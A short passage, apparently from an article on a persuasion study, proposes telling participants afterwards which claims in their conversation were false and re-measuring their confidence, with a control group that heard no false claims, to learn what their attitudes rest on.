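Researchers could learn more about what people's new attitudes are based on by telling participants after the conversation which claims were false, then asking for their opinion again. If a voter's confidence fell from 92 to 77 per cent, that would suggest the false claims had been supporting it. If it didn't fall, the voter might never have relied on those claims, or might have failed to adjust after learning the truth. To tell these apart, the researchers would need another group that had the same conversation without the false claims.
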